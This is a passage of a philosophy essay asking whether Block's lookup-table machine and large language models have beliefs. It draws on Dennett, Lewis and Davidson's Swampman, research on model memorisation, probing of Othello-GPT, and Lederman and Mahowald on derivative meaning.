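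Block answers that his opponents are making a claim about what intelligence is, so a single possible exception refutes it, even a machine nobody could build. He also considers a weaker claim, that under our laws of nature the systems that reply sensibly are exactly the intelligent ones. Something would have to explain why sensible replies and intelligence always go together. If the explanation is that intelligence requires a certain cognitive structure, which then produces sensible replies, Block thinks we should identify intelligence with that structure rather than with the replies.

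Interpretationism is a theory of what having beliefs consists in, so its defenders can't dismiss the machine merely because it would not fit in the universe. They can fall back on the weaker claim that behaviour is good evidence of belief, which keeps much of the original view. Since no table for open-ended conversation could exist, any real system that converses sensibly for an hour on whatever topic comes up must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber 2007) tries to reconcile two similar attitudes, that the test seems hopeless as a sufficient condition for intelligence and that a pass would be very convincing in practice.

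Block suggests that smaller versions of the machine might be physically possible. The programmers could restrict the conversation to Basic English, which has 850 words, or imitate someone who rambles and doesn't listen, and add some of ELIZA's tricks. McDermott replies that nobody has shown how to shrink the table enough. One obvious way to shrink it is to store the interrogator's name in one place instead of using a separate branch for every name. But a program shrunk enough to fit in the universe would have had to solve the hard problems of artificial intelligence, and it would no longer be obvious that its processing was elementary.

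### Looking for a fault in the behaviour

In another reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Ben-Yami (2005) accepts that the machine has no thoughts but argues that its behaviour already shows this. He holds that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. In his view, the example supports a version of behaviourism.

An interpretationist who likes this reply can point out that the typing machine cannot report whether it is raining outside, name an object that someone puts on the desk, or answer questions about this morning's news. Davidson's interpreter works by matching sentences to circumstances, and the only circumstances this machine responds to are other sentences. The machine also stops replying after an hour.

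Block answers all of these objections. A castaway like Robinson Crusoe knows no recent news but can still think. To deal with the surroundings, Block extends the example to a robot. He imagines Martians whose eyes work like film cameras, sending the brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. The number of possible pictures of a given size is finite, and so is the number of possible sequences of them in a given time. The same is true of the other senses if their precision is also limited. The programmers could then list every possible sequence of stimuli and store a suitable movement for each. When a rabbit runs past, the robot looks up what to do and says "rabbit".

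The time limit is harder to deal with. Block points out that people die too, and that nobody could converse for five hundred years. An objector can reply that death, boredom and limited memory merely interfere with a human ability that has no limit of its own, whereas the table itself is finite. Block agrees that people probably have such an ability under some idealisation, but says that describing it requires talking about mental mechanisms and what they would do with more memory, which a behaviourist may not do. An interpretationist has no objection to mental vocabulary, but if she relies on what the mechanisms inside a system would do, she is no longer relying on its behaviour alone.

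Programmers can repair most behavioural faults by making the table bigger. McDermott notes, for example, that Bertha should take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so the table has to store the timing of each reply as well as the words. Ben-Yami's reply is therefore more persuasive against the teletype machine than against the robot. To work against the robot, it would have to rest on a fault that no larger table could remove.

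### Dennett's amendment

Dennett responded to an early version of Block's paper at a conference in 1978, and proposed changing the definition of intelligence to require that a system reply sensibly without an exponential explosion of search. In Block's machine, each extra sentence multiplies the number of strings by 10¹⁵, whereas people converse using a brain that weighs about three pounds.

Block calls this amendment a surrender to psychologism, because it could count only one of two identically behaving systems as intelligent, based on how they process information. He also presents a dilemma. If a system only has to postpone the combinatorial explosion until the conversation ends, some version of the lookup machine may qualify. If it has to avoid the explosion altogether, people may fail, because human thought may also rely on methods that work only while problems stay small. The amendment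 would also admit other machines that Block thinks are arguably not thinking. For example, a computer could predict a person's typing by calculating the path of every particle in her body, or by simulating her psychology, without running into any explosion.

Block is right that accepting the amendment means conceding the principle, but the concession is very small, because the amendment requires economy without specifying how a system must achieve it. The requirement also does more than exclude an awkward example, since finding good answers with limited resources is much of what people admire in intelligence. It is less clear why economy should matter to belief. Whether Bertha believes that her husband is called Herb does not seem to depend on how efficiently she remembers his name.

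### Whether the pattern is real whatever produces it

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) says that a pattern exists in some data if any description of the data is more efficient than a bit-by-bit list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. His example is a frame of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. Each row has ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, so the dots form five black bars. Sending the frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. It is shorter to send "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for these dots", as long as there are not too many exceptions.

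The pattern can survive a lot of noise. If a random quarter of the dots are the wrong colour, the most efficient code for the exceptions needs about 730 bits, so mentioning the bars still saves something. If half are wrong, mentioning the bars saves nothing and the pattern is gone.

Dennett thinks the beliefs we attribute from the intentional stance are patterns of this kind in people's behavior. Predictions made from the stance are sometimes wrong, but they save an enormous amount of work. Nobody needs to trace the light to your eyes and the signals to your muscles to predict that you will duck a flying brick.

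The lookup machine does extremely well on this test. A full account of its behaviour would have to list all 10⁷⁵⁰ branches of the tree. A description of Aunt Bertha's opinions, marriage and temper might fill a book, and would predict the gist of a great many replies across them. "It looks up the reply and prints it" is shorter still, but predicts nothing without the table. Describing the machine as a believer is more useful because the tree is so large, though its size also makes the machine impossible to build.

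Dennett also suggests that different processes can produce the same pattern. He made his first set of frames by printing clean bars and adding noise. For a second set, he scattered dots around five centres, then repeatedly placed a small window at random and turned everything inside it to the majority colour. Bars gradually emerged, though no step drew one. Close inspection of the edges can reveal which process made a frame, but Dennett says it can be rational to ignore the difference and describe both kinds of frame as bars. He contrasts his view with Jerry Fodor's, which holds that beliefs are real only if the pattern also appears in structures in the brain.

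So *Real Patterns* favours accepting that the machine has beliefs, whereas Dennett meant his amendment to rule out its being intelligent. He could hold both views only if something could have beliefs without having thought or reason, which is difficult to make sense of. Engel (1995), in *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett*, objects that the notion of a pattern is too weak and indeterminate for Dennett's purposes, and that Dennett avoids saying exactly how beliefs relate to more physical levels. The lookup machine illustrates this complaint. When Lederman and Mahowald discuss prediction, they require the pattern to cover what a system would do in other circumstances. This requirement excludes a tape recording of Bertha, which cannot respond to a new question, but not a machine with an entry for every question.

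### Which versions of the theory are in trouble

An interpretationist might do better by requiring beliefs to explain behaviour as well as predict it. The machine prints "Herb" because the programmers decided that Bertha's husband was called Herb, and this explains the reply without any belief in the machine. Nothing explains why the accidental machine's replies make sense, so beliefs don't explain it either. The requirement therefore rules out belief in both machines, which is the right verdict for those who share Block's intuition. But the interpretationist has reached it by considering what produced the behaviour, so she has given up the view that behaviour alone is enough.

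The example therefore counts most against versions of interpretationism on which any possible system has beliefs if its behavior can be predicted by treating it as a believer, whatever causes that behavior. *Real Patterns* comes close to this view. Defenders of this view can consistently accept that the machine has beliefs, but they must then reject the common judgment that it has none.

Other versions of interpretationism have more ways to answer Block. Davidson held that beliefs and desires cause actions, so he could deny that a reply from a lookup table is an action caused by a belief. His later Swampman example adds a requirement about history. Lewis gave his interpreter all the physical facts, which would include the table. Block's example also challenges only the claim that good behaviour is sufficient for belief, so it does not affect the claim that a system lacks beliefs if they would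 not explain its behaviour.

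## Adding a condition on internal structure

An interpretationist who agrees with Block that the lookup machine has no beliefs can add a structural condition requiring belief-like behaviour to come from a suitable kind of internal processing. Critics of language models may hope that this condition will also exclude the models. Whether it does depends on how the models work, which researchers have learned a good deal about.

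### How much a model can memorise

Language models store some of their training text word for word. But Millière and Buckner deny that the models are literally lookup machines, because they also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured the limit on how much a model can memorise. They defined memorisation by compression. A model has memorised a passage to the extent that someone who has the model can store the passage in fewer bits, beyond any saving that comes from knowing what such texts are generally like. They could not just count the passages a model can reproduce, because a suitable prompt will get almost any string out of a model, and a model that gives the value of 2¹⁰⁰ may have calculated it.

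They then trained small models, with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), on random sequences of tokens. Random sequences contain no patterns, so a model can only get better at predicting them by memorising them. As the datasets grew, the amount each model memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. This is a lower bound on how much the models can store, because training does not always find the best settings. Estimates vary with the set-up. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites earlier estimates of 2 to 4 bits, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 for a different family of models.

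If the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter holds for much larger models, one with a trillion parameters can memorise 3.6 × 10¹² bits, or about 450 gigabytes. Block's tree needs a reply to each of the 10¹⁵ sentences that the interrogator might begin with. Storing just one bit for each reply would take almost 280 times the model's capacity, so the model could not memorise even the first set of replies.

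The exact number of bits per parameter hardly matters here. Developers often store each parameter in 16 bits, and even if all 16 held part of the table, the total would be only 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. A model could cover more sentences by treating similar ones alike, but then it would be using patterns in the language, not just looking up replies.

Morris and colleagues found signs of this change when they trained models on real text. The models memorised individual passages until they reached their capacity. When trained on more data than that, they memorised less about each passage and got better at predicting new text. The researchers also gave models the first 32 tokens of a passage and checked whether they completed it exactly. Models trained on very small datasets completed every training passage. Models trained on the largest datasets completed training passages about as often as passages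 they had never seen, so an exact match was no longer evidence of memorisation. However, Morris and colleagues had carefully removed duplicates. Ordinary training data may contain a famous speech thousands of times, which makes a model more likely to memorise it.

### Shallow rules and general methods

A sceptic can accept all this and still say that a model only combines fragments. On this view, the model has stored many examples and shallow rules, and it succeeds when a new question is similar enough to old ones. Millière and Buckner take this worry more seriously than the comparison with a lookup machine, partly because a model's performance can collapse when the wording of a task changes slightly.

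Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, reply that whether memorisation is a threat depends on what representing the world requires. If an internal state only has to carry information, a memorised fact represents the world as well as any other. Memorisation is a threat only if representation also requires something like reasoning, and in that case they point to evidence that models learn general methods.

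One of their examples is a small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a twelve-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. The network soon answered every sum in its training data correctly but did badly on sums the researchers had held back, so it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it did well on the new sums too. Nanda and colleagues examined the network and found that it was now adding by placing the numbers on a circle and combining rotations. It then lost the parts that had held the memorised answers.

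This shows that training can replace stored answers with a method. It doesn't show how much of a large language model works that way, and the evidence on that is mixed. Millière and Buckner cite a finding that language models can develop a mechanism for syllogisms that works for any subject, but that what a model has learned about the subject can override this mechanism. People are also more likely to accept an invalid argument if they find its conclusion believable, and we don't conclude from this that they have no beliefs.

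### Othello-GPT

The most closely studied case is a model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. A legal move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the whole board, which depends on every earlier move.

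Li and colleagues trained the model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3 D3", with no rules or description of the board. It learned to give legal moves high probability, although there are far too many possible games for it to have memorised them. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, when it was trained only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves, it did equally well on games that began with the fourth.

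To find out how it did this, the researchers trained probes. A probe is a separate, simpler program that predicts some fact using only a network's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes its input. Here the probes predicted whether each square was black, white or empty, and they were wrong only 1.7% of the time.

A good probe shows that the activations carry information about the board, but the model might not use that information. If the activations only recorded the list of moves, a powerful probe could itself learn the rules of Othello and work out the board from the list. So Li and colleagues also altered the activations to represent a board with one disc's colour flipped, and let the model continue. Its predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board, even for positions that no real game could reach, so the model was evidently using the information.

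One group of researchers later concluded that Othello-GPT had learned a "bag of heuristics", meaning many separate, local rules that sometimes conflict but together usually give the right result. To take an invented example, one rule might be that if someone has just played at A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, then the disc at B4 has probably changed colour. Goldstein and Levinstein describe the model as using these rules to get from the board position to its next move, while Millière and Buckner describe the rules as also producing its representation of the board. On either description, the model does not seem to apply a short set of principles, as someone who had read the rulebook would.

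A bag of heuristics is different from a lookup table. Each rule applies in a huge number of games, and many rules together cover games that nobody has played. Changing an entry in Block's tree changes the machine's reply at one point in one conversation. When Li and colleagues changed the state of one square, the model changed its predictions about several moves to fit the change. The rules can all be shallow and still share information about a common board.

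None of this settles whether Othello-GPT believes that there is a black disc on E4. Interpretationists attribute beliefs together with desires, and little of the model's behaviour needs a desire to explain it. The model learned to predict legal moves, not to win, and Millière and Buckner note that there is no evidence that it plays out possible futures on its internal board. Chalmers says that it in effect has a propositional attitude about the board, but he uses the term in a generalised sense that may also cover a thermostat. It is also unclear how closely Othello-GPT resembles a chatbot. Othello has a few exact rules, which Goldstein and Levinstein say are much like a grammar, so learning them may not count as modelling a world.

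### Three possible conditions

An interpretationist could place weaker or stronger conditions on a system's internal structure. The weakest excludes only systems that retrieve stored replies. Lewis's version of the theory requires attributions to fit all the physical facts about the system. A stricter condition requires internal states that carry information and guide the system's behavior. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) set out one such condition in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, with four requirements: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

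A good condition should exclude the lookup machine without excluding a thinker with unfamiliar processing, such as one of Block's Martians.

| Condition | Lookup machine | Language model | Martian | Still interpretationism? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval of stored replies | Excluded | Allowed, so its behaviour decides | Allowed, so his behaviour decides | Yes, with an exception added |
| Fit with all the physical facts (Lewis) | Probably has no beliefs | Depends on what is inside | Has beliefs if his states play the right roles | Yes, but not about behaviour alone |
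| Accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use (Herrmann and Levinstein) | Fails | Partly passes | Might fail uniformity | No, if it defines belief |

### Excluding only retrieval

Under the weakest condition, a system has the beliefs that best explain its behaviour, unless it produces that behaviour by looking up the whole conversation so far in a stored table and printing the reply listed there. A table that covered an hour of free conversation would be too large for any physical system to store, so the condition rules out belief only in imaginary machines.

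The condition is also too narrow to capture what bothered Block. Suppose the programmers shrink the table by storing the interrogator's name in one place. The improved machine doesn't retrieve whole conversations, but hardly anyone who thought the original had no beliefs would change their mind. If the condition excludes this machine as well, it needs a threshold for how much retrieval is too much, because ordinary programs look many things up, and so does a person who has learned the times tables by heart.

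The condition is ad hoc because it excludes the case that caused the trouble without an explanation of what is wrong with that case. It does not change the rest of the theory, since charity still determines which beliefs a system has if the condition does not exclude it.

### Lewis's interpreter

Lewis set out his version of radical interpretation in 1974, in a reply to Davidson. He imagines that we start out knowing nothing about the mind of a man called Karl, but everything about him as a physical system, including what goes on in his head. The problem is to work out from those physical facts what Karl believes, desires and means.

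Lewis's version of charity also differs from Davidson's. As Herrmann and Levinstein explain, Lewis's interpreter should attribute to Karl even the errors that we would have made with evidence and training like Karl's. If most of the human text that a system learns from contains the same mistake, Davidson's interpreter will count the system's mistake as a disagreement that needs explaining, whereas Lewis's will expect it.

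Lewis's interpreter knows that the lookup machine contains a table, but this rules out beliefs only if beliefs have to match something inside the believer. Lewis's wider theory of mind gives a reason to think they do. He held that a mental state is whatever state plays the causal role that ordinary psychology gives it. During a conversation, only the lookup machine's place in the tree changes. That single state would have to play the role of Bertha's belief about her husband's name, her irritation at silly questions and everything else in her mind, but ordinary psychology treats these as separate states that can combine in different ways.

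A lenient interpreter could reply that the machine's place in the tree depends on what the interrogator has typed and causes the next reply, which is roughly what a belief should do. Whether the machine counts as having beliefs therefore depends on how detailed the roles are. The requirement that an interpretation fit the physical facts leaves open what counts as fitting them.

The Martian can have beliefs under Lewis's version, because unfamiliar machinery can fill a causal role. *Still no lie detector for LLMs* borrows a metaphor from Quine to make a similar point about language models, which produce text like ours but differ from us fundamentally in structure and function. They are the nearest thing we have to Block's Martians, and on Lewis's view the difference doesn't by itself rule out their having beliefs. That depends on whether anything inside them plays the role of a belief.

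Lewis admitted that nobody could interpret Karl this way in practice, because nobody has all the facts about his brain. Chalmers points out that researchers come much closer with an AI system, since they can record every parameter and activation and test what it would do under other conditions. They still have to work out what the parameters and activations do.

Lewis published his version seven years before Block's paper, so he can't have designed it to get rid of the lookup machine. He wanted to know how the physical facts about a person settle the facts about that person's mind, and the inside of the head is an obvious place to look. He still chooses the best overall interpretation by principles such as charity, so his theory remains a form of interpretationism. But he gives up the claim that Block attacked, that only behaviour matters.

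### Four requirements for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein started from the practical difficulty of using bets to measure a language model's beliefs. A person can show which of two events they think more likely by choosing which one will earn them a dollar if it happens. A language model can't receive the dollar and may not care about money. They argue that a model's behaviour is limited but its internal states can be inspected, so they propose looking for one that marks sentences as true or false and helps to determine the output. The better such a state meets their four requirements, the more useful it is to think of it as a belief.

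Accuracy means that the state should usually be right on questions where the model ought to know the answer. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that seemed to read truth from a model's activations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the probes' accuracy on one set of common facts dropped from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had apparently found some other property that correlated with truth in the original sentences.

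Coherence means that the state should be logically consistent and should not change when a sentence is reworded. A model that is confident that Paris is in France should not also be confident that it isn't. Researchers can test for coherence even where they don't know the answer. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a model should not be confident of both. Coherence alone is too easy to satisfy, because a state that tracked what most Westerners believe would also be fairly coherent.

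Uniformity means the same way of reading the state should work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Use means the model should rely on the state to produce its output. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. If researchers alter the state so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" reads as false, and the model then recommends holding up a newspaper, that is evidence that it uses the state.

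The accuracy and coherence requirements closely resemble the two parts of the principle of charity, applied to an internal state instead of a speaker. Herrmann and Levinstein make this connection, and it gives a reason for the requirements that doesn't depend on wanting to exclude the lookup machine.

The lookup machine still fails the condition on internal structure, because it has no internal marker of truth that it checks before replying. A sophisticated probe could infer a great deal about what Bertha supposedly believes from the machine's position in the tree, but that inference would happen in the probe.

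Language models do better on the four requirements. Herrmann and Levinstein thought in 2024 that the evidence was inconclusive, but Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, have since tested models against all four. In large models they found states that tracked truth well, and pushing the activations towards truth or falsity reliably changed what the models did. Probes trained on varied data yielded directions that were consistent across subjects, and coherence was moderate. This is good evidence against the view that nothing inside a language model distinguishes truth from falsehood.

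The Martian might not meet the uniformity requirement. He could track truth perfectly well but store his opinions about food and music so differently that no single method could read both. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement that makes the state useful to people who want to measure it, and they expect what satisfies it to change as their methods improve. But whether a Martian believes that lunch is ready can't depend on how good our instruments are. People might not meet the requirement either. We credited each other with beliefs without first having to find a uniform mark of truth in the brain.

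The four requirements are therefore too strict as a general definition of belief. Such a definition would also replace interpretationism with representationalism, the view of Fodor and others that a belief is an internal representation with the right role. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that the uniformity requirement in particular conflicts with accounts on which beliefs need no internal representation. They propose the requirements specifically for language models, and an interpretationist can treat a model's meeting them as evidence of belief without accepting them as a definition.

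### Why behaviour still matters

Goldstein and Levinstein think that belief in language models is an easier question for representationalists than for interpretationists, because researchers have limited behavioural evidence about the models but complete access to their internals. Friedman and Duede (2026) disagree in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. They point out that people often act on things they accept but do not believe. A barrister may plan a whole defence around her client's innocence without believing in it. Her acceptance guides her actions, has to be fairly coherent and could extend to many subjects, so a similar state in a model might pass the tests for belief.

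We normally tell acceptance from belief by watching how someone acts when the situation changes. The barrister stops assuming her client is innocent when he asks to look after her house keys. If she had believed he was innocent, only evidence should have changed her mind. Friedman and Duede doubt that existing probes can detect such a fine distinction, so researchers still have to vary the evidence and the stakes and see what a model does.

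They also note that results about Othello-GPT change a good deal depending on whether researchers label the discs by colour or by whether they belong to the player whose turn it is. A probe can only find what someone has thought to look for. Researchers can reduce this problem by using interventions to check whether a label picks out something the model uses, but inspecting a model still requires interpreting it.

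### A reason to look inside

If neither a bare exception for retrieval nor the full set of four requirements is quite right, an interpretationist can ask why a system's internal structure should matter to belief at all. One answer starts from the fact that we attribute a single belief because it explains many different actions. Bertha's belief that her husband is called Herb explains what she writes on his birthday card, whom she calls for when the sink leaks and what she tells the interrogator. If that explanation is causal, as Davidson thought, something in Bertha should affect all of these actions and would change them together if it changed.

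The lookup machine has nothing like this. Each "Herb" is in its own entry, so to change the husband's name to Frank, the programmers would have to rewrite every branch that mentions him. The belief summarises the entries, but nothing in the machine corresponds to it.

A language model can have something closer to a common cause. Chalmers describes how Kevin Meng and colleagues found the part of GPT-J, an early model, that mattered most when it completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Researchers can alter that part so that the model answers "Rome" instead. The altered model also gives related answers that fit, such as advising people who want to see the tower to fly to Rome. But given the words "Rome has a tower called", it still doesn't name the Eiffel Tower. An interpreter who credited it with the plain belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome would be attributing a little too much.

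Requiring a common cause is a structural condition with a rationale. It keeps the parts of Herrmann and Levinstein's proposal that concern information and use, but drops the demand that every belief be readable in the same way. The Martian meets the condition however he stores his opinions, and a bag of heuristics can meet it too if the rules draw on something shared. The condition also fits Lederman and Mahowald's statement of interpretationism, on which beliefs have to explain behaviour, although the condition requires "explain" to mean more than "predict".

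Anyone who accepts this condition must disagree with Block about at least one case. His computer that predicts a person's typing particle by particle would meet the condition, because its simulation of her brain would contain a common cause for each of her beliefs.

The condition also does not depend on where a structure came from. If GPT-J's parameters had arisen by cosmic accident, like the tape in Block's sixteenth note, altering them in the same way would still produce the advice to fly to Rome.

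## Adding a condition on causal history

A common cause inside a system would count towards belief even if the system had come into existence a minute ago. Some interpretationists would object that a belief about dogs needs a past that involves dogs. They add a historical condition, which requires a system's states or words to have a suitable causal past. When critics say that a language model only repeats what people wrote, they often have a condition like this in mind, because they are objecting to where the model's words came from.

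### Swampman

Davidson defended a historical condition in *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987) with a story about himself. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he is standing nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks out of the swamp and greets Davidson's friends in what sounds like English. It moves into his house and appears to write articles on radical interpretation, and nobody notices a difference.

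Davidson argues that Swampman can't recognise a friend, because he has never met anyone. Swampman makes the sound "house", but he didn't learn it in a setting that could have given it a meaning. Davidson concludes that Swampman means nothing by the sounds he makes and has no thoughts.

In Davidson's view, Swampman has no thoughts because it lacks the right causal history. He adds in a note that an accidental or artificial object could think, and that Swampman only needs time to acquire that history. Davidson also cared little about materials. He wrote elsewhere that he would not change his mind about Dennett's mental powers if Dennett turned out to be made of silicon chips.

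If what someone believes depends partly on causal history, two brains in the same physical state could differ in what they believe. Davidson explains how this is possible by comparing belief to sunburn. Two people's skin can be in the same condition, but if the sun burned one person and something else burned the other, only the first is sunburned. Sunburn is still a condition of the skin, and a belief can likewise be a state of someone's brain while counting as that belief partly because of what caused it.

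### Why conversation is not enough

Davidson applies this view to machines in an essay on Turing's test. He simplifies the test so that the interrogator questions a single object and has to decide whether it thinks, not whether it is a person. If its answers are sensible and look like English, Davidson accepts that this can't be luck and that the answers must depend on knowledge of English and of the world. But the knowledge may belong to a programmer, who connected the words with things and then gave the object only rules for connecting words with other words. The interrogator sees only words, so she cannot tell whether the knowledge is the object's or the programmer's.

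Davidson proposes bringing the object into the open so that the interrogator can watch how it responds to things they can both perceive, as the radical interpreter watches a speaker respond to the rabbit. He stresses that the test fails because it hides too much of what is outside the object, not because it ignores what is inside.

Even this may not be enough. Davidson imagines someone who learned the word "dog" from creatures that look exactly like dogs but aren't, which he calls cogs. When this person meets his first real dog, he says "That's a dog", just as we would, but he is mistaken because his word applies to cogs. A computer with a camera and a suitable program might say the same thing without ever having come across a dog or a cog, and Davidson sees no reason to think it means anything. We can usually tell a lot about a person's history at a glance because we know how people learn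 to talk, but an interrogator may have to watch a machine long enough to see a history build up.

### The case for the condition and its cost

A historical condition derives from Davidson's method, so it is less ad hoc than a bare exception for lookup tables. If only seeing the moon causes someone to hold a sentence true, the sentence probably means something like "There's the moon". Davidson argues that without such causal links, we could not discover what other people think or mean. He allows that someone can learn the word "moon" without seeing the moon, but he holds that thought and language as a whole must rest on some direct connections, and that these are historical.

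This condition commits Davidson to denying thought to an exact duplicate of a thinker. We could use Davidson's beliefs and desires to predict Swampman's behaviour as well as we could predict Davidson's. For example, Swampman will defend Davidson's articles against critics. Davidson has to say that beliefs don't yet explain this behaviour but will do so after some months, even if the behaviour stays the same. Denying that Swampman thinks also fits badly with how we treat people. *Twins, Swampmen and Our Interpretive Practice*, an undated talk, points out that it would be very hard to excuse Swampman from responsibility for his actions on the ground that he was not yet a thinking creature. Jerry Fodor drew the opposite conclusion to Davidson's, holding that Swampman's word "water" means water because water is what would cause him to use it.

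The talk proposes a compromise that an interpretationist can accept. Interpreters consider both how someone has used a word and how he is disposed to use it, but they give more weight to past use. Suppose Davidson changes places overnight with a duplicate from a planet where a different liquid fills the lakes. The duplicate is disposed to call our water "water", but his years of applying the word to the other liquid override that disposition. Swampman has never used the word before, so an interpreter can go by his dispositions. Even in ordinary cases, an interpreter works out what someone meant today partly from how he uses the same words tomorrow.

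This seems a better account of interpretation than Davidson's, and it suggests a more limited role for history. The talk gives the example of another Swampman, who appeared 20,000 years ago on an uninhabited planet. He can hardly be thinking of Berkeley, which has had no effect on him. But he may still be able to think about houses, because he would recognize one by what it is for. So history may determine which particular thing a thought is about without determining whether there is a thought at all.

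Some philosophers go further than Davidson and are willing to deny that Swampman would gain thoughts even with time. The talk lists Millikan among them. *On Swampkinds* (Millikan, 1996) discusses the example from the standpoint of a theory on which content depends on selection.

Unlike Swampman, who has all the abilities of a thinker but no past, a language model has only some of those abilities and a very long causal history, nearly all of it involving text. A condition that excludes Swampman therefore doesn't automatically exclude the model; that depends on whether text can provide the right sort of connection to the world.

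### From the photocopier to the language model

Lederman and Mahowald work out how much meaning text can have if the machine that produces it has no beliefs. They start by defending the view that a model only passes on existing text, which they call bibliotechnism. They distinguish two ways a written word can have meaning. Its meaning is basic if it comes directly from a writer who has beliefs, desires and intentions, and derivative if the word inherits it from earlier writing.

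A photocopied word is a simple example of derivative meaning. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet. The same word on a photocopy of the page also refers to him, because a causal chain connects it to what the biographer wrote. This would be true even if nobody supervised the copying and a loose page had blown into a malfunctioning copier.

The next example is a program that picks single words at random from a large body of text and copies them out. Each word keeps its meaning because the program copied it from that text. But the output is nearly always gibberish, and the program would print "Shakespeare was born in 1564" only by chance. Lederman and Mahowald judge that this string is not really a sentence, and compare it to sand that the wind has blown into the shape of one.

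A two-word model chooses each word according to which words tend to follow the previous one. It might print "Shakespeare wrote plays" because "wrote" often follows "Shakespeare" and "plays" often follows "wrote". The short phrases may well be meaningful. But "Shakespeare" affects the choice of "plays" only through "wrote", so nothing connects all the parts of the sentence. Lederman and Mahowald think that longer sentences from such a model probably have no meaning as wholes, although they regard this as a borderline case.

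To show what is missing, the paper describes a program that replaces the name in a human-written sentence with another name. It might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false and perhaps a thought nobody has had before, but clearly means something. The program gets the words from one place and the structure from another, and it reliably preserves the structure. But a sentence can be grammatical and still be nonsense, as in "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail".

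Lederman and Mahowald therefore propose that the process must be causally sensitive to intelligibility. Their rough test is whether the system would reliably produce intelligible text if trained on intelligible text, and gibberish if trained on gibberish. Language models seem to pass both parts, so their new sentences can be meaningful in the way a photocopy is. The sentences inherit both the meanings of their words and the intelligibility of their arrangement from the training text.

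If this is right, an interpreter can't infer what a model believes directly from what its output means. Davidson's interpreter has to work out meaning and belief together. With a language model, the people who wrote the training text may have already given the output its meaning, but it is still an open question whether anything holds the output true.

### Marion Starlight

On the derivative account, each word inherits its meaning from earlier writing, but sometimes no such writing seems to exist. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, invent an unrelated name and give true facts about the person under that name, without revealing who it was. It described "Marion Starlight", who was born in the eighteenth century, wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, became increasingly paranoid and died in the Thermidorian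 Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre. But presumably nobody had ever called him that, so no chain of copying leads from the name back to him.

Lederman and Mahowald also suggest asking a model to draw a new picture out of keyboard characters, name its parts and then describe the picture using those names. Nobody can have referred to those parts before, because the picture did not exist. They expected models to succeed but did not measure how reliably models do so. Their argument is about what would follow from success.

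A bibliotechnist could look for human intentions elsewhere in the process. The people who rate replies in post-training might supply them, but Lederman and Mahowald suspect that models without this training can do the task well enough. The intentions might instead come from developers, just as a very precise thermometer can report a temperature nobody has thought of because its makers meant its readings to count as temperatures. But if two teams built the same model, one to score sentences and the other to chat, it would be strange if only the second team's model produced meaningful names. Finally, the user might intend the new name to refer to whoever fits the description. But a random text generator could produce the same request by chance, and the answer would still seem to be about Robespierre.

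Lederman and Mahowald think the bibliotechnist's best hope is that the reader's understanding gives the name its meaning. But they worry that a reader could make equally good sense of marks that the wind left in sand.

An interpretationist can explain the text more simply by saying that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. This also predicts how the model would answer further questions. For example, if someone asks where Starlight was born, it should say Arras. The interpretationist therefore takes the case as direct evidence that the model has intentions and the beliefs that go with them.

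The evidence is weaker than it looks, because "Starlight" could be shorthand for whoever fits the description, and every phrase in the description can inherit its meaning in the usual way. The facts about the Committee and the Thermidorian Reaction also fit Saint-Just, who served on the same committee as Robespierre and died on the same day. An interpreter could make many copies of the conversation at that point and ask for Starlight's real name in each. If nearly all the answers are Robespierre, an intention to refer to him explains them well. If the answers are divided between the two men, the model had not settled on anyone.

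### Whether the words mean anything

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025) deny that language models' outputs have even derivative meaning. They argue that words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has suitable intentions, and that language models have no such intentions.

Hattangadi and Schoubye use examples of ambiguous words to argue that intentions are necessary. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." It is a cricket bat, as everyone else can see. Most people would still judge her statement false, because she meant the animal. Similarly, "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and about footwear in Canadian English, so it matters which dialect the speaker intends to use. They extend this argument to all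 words, since any string of letters could mean anything in some possible language. The intentions need not be conscious or elaborate. It is enough that Sita has a concept of the animal and that a thought containing it leads her to speak.

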